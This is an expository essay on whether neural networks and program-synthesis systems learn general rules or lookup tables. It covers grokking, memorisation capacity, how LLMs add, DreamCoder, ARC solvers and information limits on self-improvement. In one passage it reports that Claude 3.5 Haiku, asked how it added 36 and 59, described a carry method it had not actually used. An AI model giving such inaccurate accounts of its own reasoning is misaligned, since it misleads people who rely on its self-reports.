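Even on clock arithmetic, whether a network generalises depends heavily on its depth and training settings. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained networks on a fifth of the table for addition modulo 97. With two layers, four out of five runs generalised. With four layers and the same settings, none of five did within 400,000 steps. With eight layers and additions that stabilise training, three out of five did. Changing the four-layer network's width, learning rate and weight decay together made all five runs generalise. Either too much or too little weight decay prevented generalisation. A program that tunes its own training could therefore gain a lot from finding good settings, but with bad ones it could easily conclude that a task has no rule.

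Larger tasks also differ from modular addition, which has one exact rule with no exceptions and a whole table that fits in a small file. Liu and colleagues produced grokking with images, text and molecules, so the delay is not unique to arithmetic, but they had to induce it. They attribute its dramatic form on arithmetic to the need to learn a representation. Varma and colleagues point out that the effect appears on non-arithmetic data only when the initial parameter values are large.

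They expect efficiency and learning speed to matter in realistic networks too, but they don't expect the sudden jump. The jump requires two widely separated kinds of solution, an inefficient table that the network learns quickly and an efficient rule that it learns slowly, with nothing in between. Predicting text draws on spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and each of these has many partial solutions that a network can learn at different speeds. Such a network could replace one small table after another with rules while its overall accuracy rose smoothly. Researchers would have to look inside the network to find out which parts had changed, and Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to do that for a one-layer network trained on a single arithmetic task.

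## Do large language models hold tables or rules?

A large language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, in which grammar and arithmetic follow rules and the names of capital cities do not. The model is too small to store a complete copy of that text in a lookup table. For example, one version of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, has 8 billion parameters that fill about 32 gigabytes, while its training text fills about 7 terabytes. The model could still contain many smaller tables.

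### How much a model can store

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how many bits a model stores about particular texts. This is difficult because a model can give an answer it hasn't stored. If it correctly gives all 31 digits of 2^100, it may have seen them in training or worked them out by multiplying.

Morris and colleagues use a model's probabilities to compress data, as Goldblum and colleagues did with their classifiers. They compare the trained model with a reference model, which represents general knowledge of that kind of text. If a sentence takes 100 bits with the reference model and 60 with the trained one, the 40 bits saved count as memorised, because general knowledge doesn't supply that information about the sentence. Savings that both models make count as generalisation. If the trained model needs 100 bits or more, it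 has memorised nothing about the sentence.

Researchers trained small GPT-2-style models on random tokens to find the most a model can store. Each token was drawn from a list of 2,048 and carried 11 bits, so a 64-token sequence carried 704 bits that no rule could shorten. As the training set grew, the number of stored bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision held no data.

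Other estimates are lower. Song and Ye's transformers stored 0.785 bits per parameter, and an earlier estimate for facts in language models was about 2. The studies used different models, data and ways of counting, and gradient descent may miss more compact ways to store the data. If the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter holds for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the model can store at most 29 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes), or about one bit for every 520 tokens of its training text.

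Morris and colleagues then trained models on deduplicated web text. The models memorised small collections. A model's predictions on new text got worse as the amount of training text approached its capacity, then improved quickly once the text exceeded it. Meanwhile, the model stored less and less about each passage. They suggest this may happen because a model with no room left to store passages separately has to share information between them, which leads it to general patterns. This can't be the only reason networks find rules, since some of Song and Ye's networks had room for the whole table and still generalised without delay.

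They also gave models the first 32 tokens of a training passage and checked whether they produced the rest exactly. Models trained on very small collections completed every passage. Models trained on large collections completed far fewer, and they completed unseen passages at almost the same rate, so nearly all of their exact completions were of passages that were easy to predict. This finding would not apply to passages that appear thousands of times in the training text, which the experiment excluded by removing duplicates.

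### Adding 36 and 59

Limited capacity forces a language model to compress its training text but doesn't determine how. Arithmetic is convenient for studying this, and researchers have traced how several models add two-digit numbers without writing out any steps.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, runs two calculations in parallel to add 36 and 59. One estimates the sum by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a result near 92. The other calculates only the last digit exactly, getting 5 from 6 and 9. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

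The model gets the last digit from a stored table of single-digit sums, much like the 10 × 10 table in Levesque's pamphlet. But the pamphlet's procedures pass a carry from column to column, while the model gets the tens from its estimate, which must be right to within about five. When a user asked how the model had got 95, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is not the method it had used.

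The table entry for 6 and 9 also becomes active in text that contains no written sum. In a list of scientific references, the model predicted 1995 as the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count from 1959. When researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A table of whole sums, indexed by the exact text of the question, would be no use for dating a journal, but these small entries are useful wherever a number depends on adding two others.

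Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four other models, including two sizes of Llama 3, and concluded that they use a "bag of heuristics". The heuristics are in individual neurons, which become active for particular patterns in the input. A neuron might respond to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raise the scores of all the answers in that range. No single neuron determines the answer, but many of them each raise the correct answer's score a little.

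For 36 + 59, one such neuron might raise the scores of answers from 70 to 100, another might raise those of answers from 90 to 120, and a third might raise those of answers that end in 5. The correct answer, 95, is the only one whose score all three raise.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for correct arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of the most important neurons to a recognisable type of heuristic. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the questions that fitted the heuristic fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other questions. Some accuracy remained because other heuristics still supported the right answer. The model made mistakes when its neurons gave the correct answer too little support in total, even though more heuristics applied, on average, to the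 questions it got wrong than to those it got right.

They also followed one model, Pythia-6.9B, through most of its training. The heuristics accumulated gradually, and at every stage they examined, switching off a few dozen of the relevant neurons per layer ruined the model's arithmetic. They found no sign that a rule had replaced an earlier table, as happens in grokking. However, the earliest version they examined could already do arithmetic well, so a table could have formed and disappeared before then.

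### Turning four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a method closer to the clock arithmetic of Nanda and colleagues' small transformer. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B, which got between 77% and 98% of sums right for numbers from 0 to 99. All three models represent a number by its position along a line and on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A number's position on the circle with period 10, for example, depends only on its last digit. To add two numbers, the models add the numbers' angles on each circle.

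| Period | Turn for 36 | Turn for 59 | Position of the sum | Answers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | odd numbers |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | 95 and 195 |

Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the largest circle, so the extra circles guard against small errors, as they do in the small transformer. The line presumably separates 95 from 195.

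To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J one sum and replaced its internal representation of the first number with the one from a second sum. This raised the score of the second sum's answer by 8.34. When they inserted only the part described by the line and the four circles, which takes nine coordinates, the score still rose by 7.21. A polynomial fit raised it by only 3.09. For whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the circles and line did worse than a general-purpose summary of the same size, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

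The heuristics and the circles overlap considerably. For example, a neuron that supports every answer ending in 5 is a heuristic, and it also marks a position on the circle with period 10. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such periodic features but consider them only part of the mechanism.

More recently, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) connected the two descriptions. It identified 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1-8B that do much of the adding. They fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the neurons in each group together move the sum to the correct position on the circle for that period. Switching off all 28 cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons of this kind in the layer, while leaving the 28 on, cut it only to 86%. Removing just the two neurons with period 2 made the model give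 more probability to neighbouring answers that were odd when the correct sum was even, or even when it was odd.

### Six months after August

Llama 3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons for questions that don't look like sums. To find the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues transferred the intermediate result into an ordinary addition question, the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Although the model represents the months on a circle, it doesn't find the answer by moving halfway round. It uses the same addition method for weekdays and hours.

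Many of the model's mistakes with months come from converting the sum to a month. For questions it got wrong, such as the month twenty months after October, the transfer still produced the correct sum (30) 63% of the time. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model does this conversion. It could use a small table, which would fit with its trouble on answers that wrap around to the start of the year, but the experiments don't show whether it does.

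The size of the mechanism doesn't rule out a table either. The 28 neurons have three lists of 4,096 weights each, or about 344,000 weights in total. At 3.6 bits per weight, they could store about 1.2 million bits, while a table of all 10,000 sums of two numbers up to 100 needs only about 80,000. The evidence against a table is that the neurons respond in a regular way and are used in several tasks. A rule would save no space if the model used it only for two-digit sums, but it saves space each time another task can use the same neurons.

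How a model divides numbers into tokens affects which mechanism it learns. Llama 3.1 reads any number up to 999 as one token, so it doesn't receive the digits separately. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models trained only on addition develop circles when the numbers span several tokens, because each token of the answer is then a sum modulo 1,000. If the whole answer fits in one token, several strategies work, and whether circles appear depends on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. *Assign and Add* (2026) found the periodic mechanism in a model trained on modular sums that combine several steps. Circles are therefore common, but networks can also add in other ways.

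They can also be imprecise. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites recent work on mistakes in ten-digit addition and explains that the wrong answers tend to be off by one because noise pushes the signal for a carry across the boundary between two digits. An exact rule either carries or doesn't, so it works for numbers of any length. If a model handled each column correctly 99.9% of the time, it would get 99% of ten-digit sums right but only about 90% of hundred-digit sums.

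### Predicting orbits, and adding longer numbers

Accurate predictions can also come from rules much narrower than the one that produced the data. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it predicted the later positions of planets very accurately. Newton's law uses one formula for every solar system, giving the force between a planet and its star from their masses and distance apart. To test whether the model had learned this law, the researchers trained it further to output forces and searched for the formula that best matched its outputs. The formulas they found made no physical sense and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

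This does not show that the model stored orbits in a table, since its predictions held for orbits outside its training set. Kepler described how planets move along ellipses decades before Newton explained why, and such a description is also a rule. But a rule for paths is no help with forces, so the model could not apply what it had learned to a closely related question. Or the model may have had some version of the law that the extra training failed to bring out, though the changing formulas make this less likely.

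In 2024 Sean McLeish and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers with up to 20 digits, and the best reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit numbers. The number of possible pairs grew from about 10^40 to about 10^200, while the number of parameters stayed the same. If errors in different columns are independent, 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums means that about one column in 10,000 is wrong. Over this range, the network passes the test for being more than a lookup table.

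The researchers had helped the transformer by marking each digit with its position in the number, so that digits in the same column had the same marker. Without such help, transformers usually do badly on sums longer than those in their training data. The researchers supplied this representation, just as Samuel supplied the features for his checkers program.

### Facts that follow no rule

A language model would need stored answers even if it found every rule in its training text. English speakers can form "jumped" by rule but have to remember "went". By the counting argument, any program needs about a thousand bits to store a thousand unrelated yes-or-no facts.

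Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study a simple case in which a learner needs both a table and a rule. Each input is a list of random numbers. A hidden rule multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and answers yes if the total is positive. Most training examples follow this rule, but a fraction ε are "facts", whose labels come from a coin flip. The training data doesn't mark which examples are facts.

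The learner has two error rates. The memorisation error is the share of facts it gets wrong when tested on them again. The generalisation error is the share of new inputs on which it disagrees with the rule. With 1,000 examples and ε = 0.2, about 200 are facts. A learner that applies only the rule makes no generalisation errors but gets about half of the facts wrong, because their labels are coin flips that agree with the rule half the time. A plain lookup table gets every fact right but can only guess on new inputs.

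During training, the facts are indistinguishable from labelling errors, like the random labels in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but the learner has to memorise the facts.

A learner that uses a single weighted sum can't do both well. Kernel methods, which answer by measuring similarity to stored examples, can. In the version that Farné and colleagues analyse, the similarity of two inputs behaves as if it were

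K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²,

where ρ is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for unrelated ones, and μ₁ and μ⋆ set the weights of the two terms. If each input has 10,000 numbers, ρ for two unrelated inputs is typically about 0.01, so ρ² is about 0.0001. The second term is therefore tiny unless the learner meets an input it has stored. This term can correct the answer for a stored fact while hardly affecting any other input, which leaves the first term free to represent the rule.

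For kernel methods that minimise squared error, they derived the best balance between the terms:

μ₁/μ⋆ = 1/√(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

At this ratio, a learner can store every fact and still apply the rule as well as any method of this type. The ratio is about 1.03 when a tenth of the examples are facts and 0.44 when half are, so a larger share of facts requires more weight on storage. If μ₁ is too large, the learner must forget some facts to apply the rule as well as possible, while a μ₁ that is too small lets it store all the facts but makes it learn the rule less well.

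These methods also need more examples than the best possible learner of the rule. Once examples are plentiful, having a hundred times as many cuts these methods' generalisation error by a factor of about 10 and the best learner's by a factor of about 100. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can match the faster rate while also memorising the facts.

Kernel methods use a fixed measure of similarity, but networks can learn their own representation. To compare the two, the researchers trained networks on 6,144 photographs. Most showed correctly labelled cats and dogs, but 1,228 showed cars, each labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. The researchers then froze everything except the last step and refitted it with different penalties on large weights, from zero upwards. A stronger penalty makes the network less likely to store exceptions.

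With a random, untrained representation, the model forgot many of the cars at the setting that worked best on new cats and dogs. A two-layer network that had learned its representation did better on both, though improving one still meant doing somewhat worse on the other. A four-layer network got every car right at the setting that worked best on new cats and dogs. The conflict between rules and facts seems to depend heavily on the representation, though Farné and colleagues caution that the extra layers may not be the only reason for the improvement. The experiment may also have made the task easier by using cars for all the facts, since a network that can tell cars from animals can handle them separately. Separating exceptions this way may be harder with irregular verbs, which look much like regular ones.

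### Giving a language model its own table

If a model has to store facts anyway, its designers can put them where retrieving them takes little computation. Engram, a lookup module built by Cheng and colleagues at Peking University and the AI company DeepSeek, does this for short runs of text. Models performed best when the table got 20 to 25% of the spare capacity, but the exact share wasn't critical, since a model that gave it about 60% still did roughly as well as one with no table.

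The table's output depends only on the last few tokens, so it can be wrong for the context. Different token sequences also share slots, so a lookup can return an unrelated entry. The network therefore compares each retrieved entry with its own representation of the text so far and reduces the entry's influence almost to zero if the two conflict.

Cheng and colleagues then built a 27-billion-parameter model with a table and compared it with one that had no table but used the same number of parameters and amount of computation. The table raised scores by 3.4 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 5.0 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, and by 2.4 on the MATH test. On one test of finding several items in a long document, the score rose from 84.2 to 97.0. Their measurements suggest that the table helps with reasoning because it frees the early layers from reconstructing stock phrases,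 which leaves more of the network for computing.

They also enlarged the table while keeping the rest of a smaller model fixed. As the table grew from about 258,000 to 10 million slots, the prediction error fell by a similar proportion with each doubling, with no extra computation per token. The table can be stored in a computer's ordinary memory instead of on the more expensive chips that run the network. A table with 100 billion parameters stored this way slowed the model by less than 3%.

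Nothing in that range suggests a size at which the table is complete. A program can stop growing once it has learned to add, but not if it must also know the facts in a growing body of text. The length test from the start therefore has to apply to each skill separately. A language model can pass it for addition while the part that stores names and dates continues to grow.

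## Can a program learn to write its rules as code?

Researchers had to trace individual neurons to find out how a language model adds. A rule written as code is easier to examine, because people can read it, measure its length and run it on new inputs. Program synthesis is the task of finding a program that fits given input-output examples.

Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reverse Engineering*, illustrate the task with eight pairs:

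| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(n) | [] | [2] | [3] | [2, 2] | [2, 3] | [2, 2, 2] | [2, 2, 3] | [2, 3, 5] |

A list of eight if-statements fits all eight examples: if n is 1, return an empty list, if n is 2, return [2], and so on. This is a lookup table written as code, and it has no answer for 9 or 100. A prime factorisation program also fits the examples and takes only a few lines. It starts with d = 2. As long as n is above 1, it checks whether d divides n. If it does, the program records d and divides n by it. Otherwise, it adds 1 to d. For 100, this gives [2, 2, 5, 5].

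Both programs get all eight examples right, and the list is easier to find because a program can build it by copying the examples. The examples alone don't rule out the list, but someone describing the program they want in words can do so by asking for prime factors.

### Trying the simplest programs first

Dong and colleagues built DIO-Agent, a system that improves a program through many small edits. A language model proposes an edit, and the system runs the edited program and shows the model which examples the program got wrong.

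The model is instructed to try simple kinds of program before complicated ones: first a fixed answer, then a variable, then an if-statement, then a loop. In the prime factorization example, returning an empty list works only for 1, and returning [n] works for 2 and 3 but not for 4. An if-statement that divides once by 2 gets 4 and 6 right, but it gives [2, 4] for 8. Changing the "if" to a loop fixes 8, and adding a second loop that tries larger divisors makes the program work for every number.

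The system also reveals the examples in stages, from easy to hard, and begins each stage with the best program from the one before. It chooses between programs by

score = accuracy − 0.1 × complexity − 0.1 × copying,

where complexity can measure a program's length or running time, and copying measures how much of its text repeats the examples. The complexity penalty works a little like minimum description length, except that its weight is a setting someone picked.

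In the tests, the system saw eight examples of each task, and a task counted as solved only if the final program also got 15 hidden examples right. With the language model DeepSeek V3.2, DIO-Agent solved 58.6% of tasks, averaged over four groups. The same model solved 32.2% when it wrote programs directly, and the best rival system solved 49.6%. DIO-Agent's score fell to 51.3% without the stages and to 53.8% without the simple-first order. In a separate comparison, choosing the best of 40 independent attempts solved 40.3% of tasks, while 40 rounds of editing solved 63.7%.

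Eight examples are far too few for the Occam bound to guarantee anything. Eight yes-or-no answers, for instance, can distinguish at most 256 rules. Much of the information needed to pick the right program must therefore come from the language model, which was trained on a lot of human code, and from the preference for simple programs.

### DreamCoder's growing library

A rule's length depends on the language, so a program that can extend its language can shorten rules it hasn't found yet. A system from 2020, which Ellis, Wong and colleagues describe in *DreamCoder*, does this by repeating three steps:

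1. **Solve tasks.** The system tries out programs for each task, starting with those that a neural network rates as most likely, and keeps up to five that work.
2. **Extend the library.** It looks for code that the solutions share. If moving a shared piece into the library as a new function makes the library and the solutions shorter in total, it does so.
3. **Train the search.** It writes random programs with the new library and runs them to create practice tasks. It then trains the network to predict which programs solve these tasks and the real ones. The 100 to 200 real tasks would be too few to train a network on their own.

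Suppose the system has solved two tasks, doubling every number in a list and subtracting 1 from every number. If its language has no function for going through a list, each program must include its own instructions to stop if the list is empty and otherwise change the first number and repeat with the rest. In DreamCoder's notation, the first program takes 17 words and symbols and the second takes 16, for a total of 33, not counting brackets.

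The two programs differ only in what they do to each number. The system can move everything else into a function, which programmers call "map", that applies any given operation to every item of a list. Defining map takes 17 symbols, and each program then needs only six to call map and specify "z + z" or "z − 1". The total falls from 33 symbols to 29. Each additional program of this kind adds six symbols instead of about 16, so ten programs take 77 symbols instead of roughly 165.

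Shared code is often hard to spot because two programs can do the same thing with different code. To find the function map, the system had to consider about 10^14 ways to rewrite each program. Listing them one by one would have taken centuries, but Ellis and colleagues devised a compact way to store them all that takes minutes to compute.

New functions can build on earlier ones. In a set of list problems, the system first learned a function that keeps only the items that meet a condition, then used it to build one that finds the largest number, and then one that finds the nth largest. With that last function, it could sort a list by collecting the largest number, the second largest and so on. The sorting program makes five function calls, and the system found it in under ten minutes. In the original language, the same program makes 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding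 it by trying programs one by one would have taken more than 10^72 years.

The library helps so much because it shortens the program, which leaves far fewer possible programs to search. With 20 functions to choose from at each of 32 steps, there are about 4 × 10^41 possible programs. If the library doubles the choice to 40 functions but cuts the program to five steps, there are about 100 million.

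Ellis and colleagues also tested the system on text editing tasks, such as turning "Alan Turing" into "A.T." Before learning, it solved 3.7% of 108 test problems within ten minutes each. After learning from 128 other tasks, it solved 79.6%. They also compared it with versions that stored whole solutions for reuse, as a kind of lookup table, without extracting the parts the solutions shared. The full system solved more new problems than these versions in every field they tried.

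In another experiment, DreamCoder started without map and similar functions. It had only a few basic operations from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp, plus a way for a function to call itself. After about five days on 64 processors, it had solved all 20 introductory programming tasks and reinvented map. Unlike Samuel's and Quinlan's programs, DreamCoder produced useful building blocks on its own. However, people chose its tasks, and some had to be easy enough to solve before the library contained anything new.

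### Learning from failed programs

DreamCoder extends its library only with programs that work. On harder problems, an untrained system may write thousands of programs before one works, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI) is a set of such problems that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. The change might be to mirror the grid or to extend a line until it hits an obstacle. A grid can have up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours, so there are 10^900 possible grids of the largest size alone, too many for any table to cover.

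*CodeIt* (Butt, Manczak and colleagues, 2024) trained a small language model on its own failures. Suppose a puzzle requires mirroring the grid from left to right, and the model writes a program that flips it upside down. The program fails, but it correctly solves a different puzzle, in which every output is the input upside down. CodeIt runs the program and replaces the puzzle's intended outputs with the program's actual ones. It then adds the relabelled puzzle and the program to the training data, so the model can learn from any program that runs.

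CodeIt alternates between writing up to 24 programs for each puzzle and training on the results. After 100 rounds, it had solved 59 of the 400 evaluation puzzles, a record at the time. Without relabelling, it solved 42 and stopped improving after about 30 rounds. For 53% of the puzzles it had solved, the full method found a shorter program in a later round.

CodeIt had a lot of help. It wrote its programs in a language that a person had designed for ARC, with ready-made functions for tasks such as mirroring a grid. It also started with human-written solutions to 400 training puzzles and thousands of random variations on them. Without the variations, it solved only 20 puzzles.

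*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) describes SOAR, a system whose language models write ordinary Python without the special language or the human solutions. For each puzzle, a model writes 3,000 programs, then tries 3,000 times to repair promising ones, using the differences between their outputs and the right answers. SOAR then chooses an answer by weighted vote, giving more weight to the outputs of more accurate programs. Relabelled programs and successful repairs become training data for the next round.

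Pourcel and colleagues used five language models with between 7 and 123 billion parameters. On the 400 puzzles of the public test set, they solved the following percentages:

| Model size | Search, no training | Trained on its own attempts | Trained on all five models' attempts | After two rounds on the test puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14.3 | 19.9 | 33.0 | 36.3 |
| 14 billion | 19.9 | 24.5 | 39.1 | 42.8 |
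| 32 billion | 25.3 | 28.0 | 41.1 | 44.4 |
| 72 billion | 25.6 | 34.6 | 39.8 | 44.9 |
| 123 billion | 26.3 | 28.5 | 40.1 | 45.5 |

The last column includes training on attempts at the test puzzles, using only the example pairs given to every solver. All five models, combined by voting, solved 52% of the puzzles.

Search without training stopped helping the smallest model after about 5,200 attempts per puzzle, so searching longer would not have produced this improvement. Most models learned much more from attempts pooled across models than from their own. The smallest gained under six points from its own attempts and another 13 from the pool, although the pool was also larger and covered more rounds. Much of the improvement therefore came from models solving different puzzles and learning from one another.

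Relabelling mattered less than it had for CodeIt. In a test on training puzzles with the 14-billion-parameter model, training only on correct programs raised the share solved from 29.3% to 34.7%, and training on a mixture of good and bad relabelled programs raised it to 36.5%. On the training puzzles, four rounds added 27 percentage points for the smallest model and 19 to 24 for the others, but later rounds tended to add less. Pourcel and colleagues suspect the gains shrank because the models' programs had become too similar. They don't know whether the slowdown is a limit of self-training or only of their method.

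### Where the ARC benchmarks stand now

Two harder versions have followed. ARC-AGI-2 has the same kind of puzzle. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in that year's contest solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that the winner of the next contest, Yi-Chia Chen, solved 91.25%, and that four teams scored above 85%. Entries had to run offline. The best score in the ARC-AGI-3 contest was 72.56%.

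Large commercial models have improved on the games just as quickly. The blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7 in the months after the release. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In that test, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It reached 99.9% in a second setup that preserved its earlier reasoning, EconoTimes reported in October 2026. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% in the second setup.

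Some of the best current systems write programs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Several copies of a language model write and test programs separately, then the system inspects their solutions and revises the answers. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, where it scored 75.56%, the system makes a few moves at a time to test guesses about the rules. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Playing doesn't change the model's parameters, so everything the system learns about a game is in these files or in the text it is currently working with. Frieder credits the scores to many design choices rather than any single one.

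At the other extreme, Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a system that uses no neural network and searches for the programs that best compress a puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest with 24%, it reached 31.53%, so the two must have solved partly different puzzles.

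Other methods never write a program. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on the puzzles' example pairs to produce the answer grids directly. This took an hour and a half on one graphics card. The model solved 44% of the original public puzzles, close to the scores of SOAR's larger models, but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Writing code is therefore only one good way to solve these puzzles, so a high score doesn't show that a system wrote code.

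### What hidden tests catch

A list of if-statements can match every visible example but can match a hidden one only by luck, so hidden examples expose most lookup tables. In Dong and colleagues' results, 42 of 115 runs on tasks without images failed the hidden tests, and 36 of those 42 had matched every visible example. These 36 programs averaged 834 characters, compared with 250 for the successful ones.

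Seventeen of the 18 programs that kept getting shorter over the stages passed the hidden tests, compared with only 9 of the 34 that kept getting longer. The growing programs probably failed more often because the system was adding a patch for each new example. Harder tasks need longer programs, but the pattern remained after Dong and colleagues allowed for difficulty. A program that writes code could therefore treat growing length as a warning sign before anyone runs a hidden test.

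Addition was among the tasks DIO-Agent got wrong. For numbers in base 7, its program matched all eight visible examples but none of the 15 hidden ones. For binary numbers, it got 11 of the 15 hidden examples right. The underlying language model has surely seen code for addition many times, but it had to recognise the task from the examples.

### What a program that passes can still get wrong

A program can fall somewhere between a plain list of the examples and the right rule. One such program divides n by 2, 3 and 5 as many times as possible and then writes down whatever is left. It fits all eight examples in the factorisation task and is right for every number up to 48. It first fails at 49, which it leaves whole instead of splitting into 7 × 7. Its only other mistakes up to 100 are at 77, 91 and 98, but it gets most numbers in the millions wrong.

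If the hidden tests were 15 random numbers from 1 to 100, this program would pass all of them more than half the time. Even a program that is wrong on a tenth of inputs passes 15 random tests about 21% of the time (0.9^15). A tester needs about 300 tests to be 95% sure of catching any program that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs.

Adding 7 to the program's list of divisors would make it correct for numbers up to 120, and adding 11 as well would make it correct up to 168. The program would need another prime each time the range grew, so it contains a lookup table of primes. The loop that tries every divisor needs no additions. A tester can only tell the two apart by trying larger numbers.

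More tests of the same kind would not solve this problem. For the core tasks in Dong and colleagues' benchmark, both the visible and the hidden inputs are sequences of 3 to 10 items, so a program that works up to 10 items but fails at 11 would pass every test. The Occam bound also applies only to inputs of the kind already tested. Checking whether a rule keeps working as inputs grow requires testing it on longer inputs than those used to learn it.

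Repeated testing also weakens the evidence. If a thousand different programs are each wrong on a fifth of inputs, about 35 of them will pass 15 random tests. In the 2025 ARC contest, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, so some would have done well on any fixed set of puzzles partly by chance. Using separate private puzzles for the final ranking reduces this problem.

ARC scores are also a poor measure of the individual programs. A solver gets credit for the right output grid, and SOAR chooses its grid by a vote among programs. Some of the programs that voted for the right grid may have relied on an incidental feature of that puzzle, such as the size of its grids, and would fail on another puzzle with the same rule. Testing the programs themselves would require running each one on many new grids.

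Even a correct rule may be too slow to use. The factorisation loop works for every whole number above zero, but for the product of two 20-digit primes it would have to try at least 10^19 divisors. At a billion divisors a second, that would take more than 300 years. The examples also don't specify the answer for 0 or −12, so two correct programs could give different answers for those inputs.

A program can find some of these mistakes if it can choose its own examples. On a quarter of their tasks, Dong and colleagues let DIO-Agent pick inputs and receive the correct outputs. It solved 60.8% of these tasks, against 46.6% for AlphaEvolve, an earlier system in which a language model edits programs. A program could check whether its list of divisors was too short by requesting the correct output for 49, provided that something else could supply it.

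## Can a program learn more than was put into it?

An outside source gave DIO-Agent the correct outputs for the new inputs it queried. An isolated program, with only its own code, some memory and plenty of time, has no such source. Some writers argue that it therefore can't improve itself much, because calculation only rearranges the information a program starts with. The mathematics behind this argument is correct, but the dispute is over whether a better program needs more information.

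### The log t limit

Take a deterministic program that receives no input. Anyone with a copy of its original code can recreate its entire memory at any later moment by running the code for the same number of steps. The code and the number of steps therefore describe everything the program has written, including any new version of itself. If p is the original program, s its state after t steps, and K the Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces an object), then

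K(s) ≤ K(p) + K(t) + c,

where c is the fixed cost of the instruction "run this code for that many steps". Writing down t takes about log₂ t bits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends.

A computer that takes a billion steps a second takes about 10^18 steps in 30 years. Since log₂ 10^18 is about 60, that number of steps can be written in about 60 bits, the size of about eight letters of plain text. In that time a million-bit program could rewrite all of its code and store a vast number of notes, yet the shortest description of the result would grow by less than a hundred bits, apart from the constant. Finzi and colleagues give the general rule that the output of any deterministic transformation is at most as complex as the input plus the transformation, plus a constant.

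Shannon's information theory has a similar result, the data-processing inequality. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits that knowing Y tells you about X, on average. If a program computes Z from Y alone, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

Suppose a fair coin lands out of sight, and a faulty sensor reports the wrong side 10% of the time. The report carries roughly 0.53 bits of information about the coin. A program that has only the report can never get more information than that about the coin, however long it runs, and neither can any successor it builds.

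### Mahoney's model and the complexity barrier

Matt Mahoney, a specialist in data compression, wanted an exact account of self-improvement without outside help. In *Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008), he asked the SL4 mailing list for a simulation in which agents improve themselves (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). He ruled out agents that receive advice, and also genetic algorithms, in which agents change at random and survive only if they pass a test they did not choose.

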